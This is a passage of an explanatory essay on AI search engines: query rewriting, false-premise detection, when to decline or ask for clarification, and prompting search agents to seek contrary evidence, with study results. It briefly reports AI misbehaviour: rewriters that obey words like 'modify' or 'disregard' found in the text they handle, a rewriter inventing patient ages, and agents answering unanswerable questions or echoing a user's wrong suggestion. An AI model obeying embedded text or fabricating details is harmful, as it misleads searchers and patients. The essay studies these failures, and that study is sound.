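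If a rewriter wrongly adds "how to make" to a search for "crepe cake", the searcher gets the wrong video. Turning "full moon hospital admissions" into "why hospital admissions rise at full moon" would be the same kind of mistake, but it could leave the searcher with a false belief.

Rewriting a prompt often improves the answer. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) had models rewrite prompts whose responses had dissatisfied users in real chatbot conversations. (This is a different Sarkar from the one who defended absurd answers.) When GPT-4o both rewrote the prompts and answered them, it judged the new response better about 80 percent of the time. The researchers called ties far more often than GPT-4o did, in 23 percent of the pairs they rated.

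The researchers also found added assumptions in 74 of 100 rewritten prompts they checked. They considered the assumptions "very" plausible in 65 percent of those 74 prompts and were less sure about the other 26 or so. Nearly all the rewrites kept at least part of the user's intent. The plausibility of an assumption had no clear relationship to whether the new response was better.

Rewrites worked somewhat better later in a conversation, when the model had more context. A keyword search usually has no earlier conversation to draw on. Sarkar and colleagues include an example prompt, "Ruleta Casino", that is practically a keyword query.

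Some rewriting failures resembled those of the AI Overviews that treated "disregard" as a command. When a prompt began with "modify", for example, the rewriter sometimes carried out the instruction instead of rewording it.

A rewriter may also add details that are typical of the kind of text it is writing. In *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026), models rewrote patients' own accounts of their symptoms in the style of a medical case description. In 34 percent of the rewrites, the model added a numerical age that the patient's account hadn't mentioned, and the typical error was eight years. Yet rewriting raised average accuracy on the medical questions by 2.2 percentage points among the 11 models that could follow the instruction. Checking only the final answers would have shown this improvement but missed the invented ages.

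Search researchers have long known that extra terms can pull a search away from what the user wanted. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) calls this query drift. Chatbots that search several times may be especially prone to it. Amani and colleagues found that later searches in a conversation became more specific and used more terms from earlier results. A small but growing share of the terms came from the model's own knowledge. If the first search picks up a doubtful claim, later ones could easily repeat it.

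Even a rewrite that adds nothing can change the answer. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that decide whether to look anything up. When people reworded questions without changing the meaning, one model's decision reversed in up to 55 percent of cases.

Turning a short search into a friendly sentence can also make retrieval worse. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) used a model to reword real Bing searches more informally, which made them much longer. The top five passages then contained the answer for 40 percent fewer searches with one retrieval model and 16 percent fewer with another. An engine that rewrites "full moon hospital admissions" as a neutral question should therefore search for the original words too.

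### Declining to answer or asking what the searcher meant

An engine can decline to answer or ask for clarification instead of guessing. Language models aren't very good at doing this at the right times, and giving them a search tool can make them worse at it.

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. Some of the unanswerable questions had a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Others asked about unknown facts or left out necessary information, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", where "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. A model passed these questions if it withheld a direct answer by expressing doubt, asking for clarification or saying that it didn't know.

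Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but lowered the pass rate on the unanswerable ones from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose pass rate fell by more than half. The other eight models dropped by about 2.5 points on average. Questions with missing information, which are the most like keyword queries, were the hardest. With search, the models passed only 22 percent of them.

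The six models in this analysis passed 89 to 99 percent of the time when the retrieved pages contained only evidence that a question had no answer, but 16 to 20 percent of the time when the pages contained only evidence that seemed to support an answer. Pages of the first kind made up at most 22 percent of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. A query for the stock symbol for Mars is difficult for the same reason.

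Xie and colleagues then tried four remedies on the same six models:

| Change | Correct on answerable questions | Passed on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may decline | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show it examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have it judge first whether the question has an answer | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add pages explaining why questions have no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% |

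The three changes to the instructions helped with 10 to 13 of every 100 unanswerable questions, but reduced correct answers by about 1.5 to 2 per 100 answerable questions. These figures are averages, and results varied somewhat between models. For example, telling Llama 3.3 that it could decline reduced its accuracy on answerable questions by 5.5 points. Adding pages helped less, perhaps because the new pages ranked too low for the models to find them.

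Declining to answer suits a search for a made-up saying, since there is nothing to find. It would be a poor response to "full moon hospital admissions", because researchers have studied the question and the searcher may want those studies. How much declining hurts the searcher also depends on the product. If Google withholds an AI Overview, the searcher still has a page of links, but a chatbot that declines gives the user no other results.

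Asking a question is more useful when the possible readings need very different answers. Sarkar and colleagues recommend it early in a conversation, when a model has little basis for guessing. But the searcher has to reply before getting anything, and people who type four words into a search box probably don't expect a question in return. For Georgia, an engine could give both capitals. For the full moon query, it could state what the studies found and offer the other readings as links. These would be much like the refinement bubbles that Google has tested, but the first answer wouldn't depend on a guess.

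### Telling a search agent to look for contrary evidence

Some systems search repeatedly and choose which pages to open. The simplest check is to instruct such a system to look for evidence that it might be wrong.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with questions about fictional people and events, so the models couldn't answer from memory. One question was who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". The user suggested a wrong name, admitted being unsure and asked the agent to check. Three short documents supported the correct author and three the wrong one. The agent could search or open a document up to eight times in total.

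Some agents also received an extra instruction, either to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source supporting each candidate answer they had seen. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the wrong suggestion lowered each model's accuracy without these instructions, and how much each instruction then changed it.

| Model | Loss from wrong suggestion | Seek contrary evidence | Read both sides |
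|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Seeking contrary evidence helped Qwen3-Next a great deal, while reading both sides barely helped. The model opened documents supporting the correct answer 22.5 points more often when told to seek contrary evidence, but only 4 points more often when told to read both sides. The likely reason is that an agent can only read both sides if its searches have found both.

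A suggestion can shape what an agent finds. The wrong candidate's name appeared in 14 percent of Luna's searches without the suggestion and 79 percent with it. Documents supporting the correct answer also appeared in its results far less often with the suggestion. A keyword query contains no such suggestion, but a rewriter that guessed at a claim could affect later searches in the same way.

With no extra instructions, MiniMax M2.5 often gave the wrong answer even after opening a document that supported the correct one. When told to seek contrary evidence, it opened more of these documents, but its accuracy fell.

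These tests were exploratory. The documents were typically only 17 or 18 words long, and real web pages are much harder to assess. The tests of the instructions also covered only cases where the user's suggestion was wrong, so they don't show whether an agent told to look for contrary evidence would abandon a correct answer. Some models may not need the instruction, since a wrong suggestion had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

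### What false alarms cost

Any check will sometimes challenge a query that has no false assumptions. How much this matters depends heavily on how common false assumptions are.

Take an invented detector that catches 80 percent of false assumptions and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound queries. If a share *p* of queries contain a false assumption, the share of its flags that are right is 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)). For every 1,000 queries, this gives:

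| Queries with a false assumption | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 13% | 104 | 87 | 54% |
| 25% | 200 | 75 | 73% |

The 25 percent row matches the rate of false assumptions in CREPE, the collection of Reddit questions. Yu and colleagues put the rate for Google questions below 5 percent, so a detector that looks good on the Reddit questions could annoy most of the people it interrupts on Google.

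Wrongly flagging fewer sound queries would improve the accuracy of a detector's flags much more than catching more false assumptions. If 5 percent of queries contain a false assumption, a detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged about 10 percent of sound queries would be right in only 34 percent of its flags. A detector that caught 80 percent but wrongly flagged only 2 percent of sound queries would be right in 68 percent.

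The 13 percent row comes from Wang and colleagues, who labelled 100 questions from real chatbot conversations and found false presuppositions in about 13. When they weighted their results by that rate, answering directly, without a check, scored best overall. But with only 100 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 8 to 21 percent.

Wang and colleagues used an automated tool to adjust Gemini 3 Flash's instructions, using example questions with and without false presuppositions. When the model also had all the reference passages about cancer, the new instructions raised its average score on questions with false presuppositions from 2.74 to 3.53 out of 5, but lowered its score on other questions from 4.99 to 4.80. At those scores, the new instructions raise the overall average if more than about 19 percent of questions contain a false presupposition. Patients' questions may well pass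 that threshold, since Wang and colleagues expect higher rates in medicine.

The instructions to decline that Xie and colleagues tested help overall at a lower share of unanswerable questions. Showing models examples of declining raised scores by 13.2 points on unanswerable questions and lowered them by 1.8 points on answerable ones, so it improves the overall score if more than about 12 percent of questions are unanswerable.

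Both thresholds treat the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. Letting a false belief about a cancer treatment stand could be far worse than questioning a true one. With the invented detector, if 5 percent of queries contain a false assumption, there are about 2.4 false alarms for every correct flag. Acting on the flags is then worthwhile only if a correct flag does more than 2.4 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. An engine can meet that condition by choosing a response that does little harm when the flag is wrong, such as leaving out a snippet.

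With keyword queries, a detector can also correctly identify a claim as false but wrongly assume that the searcher believes it. The nurse who typed "full moon hospital admissions" to find figures would lose almost nothing if the answer opened with what the large studies found, but would have good reason to be annoyed if it opened with "Contrary to what you may think".
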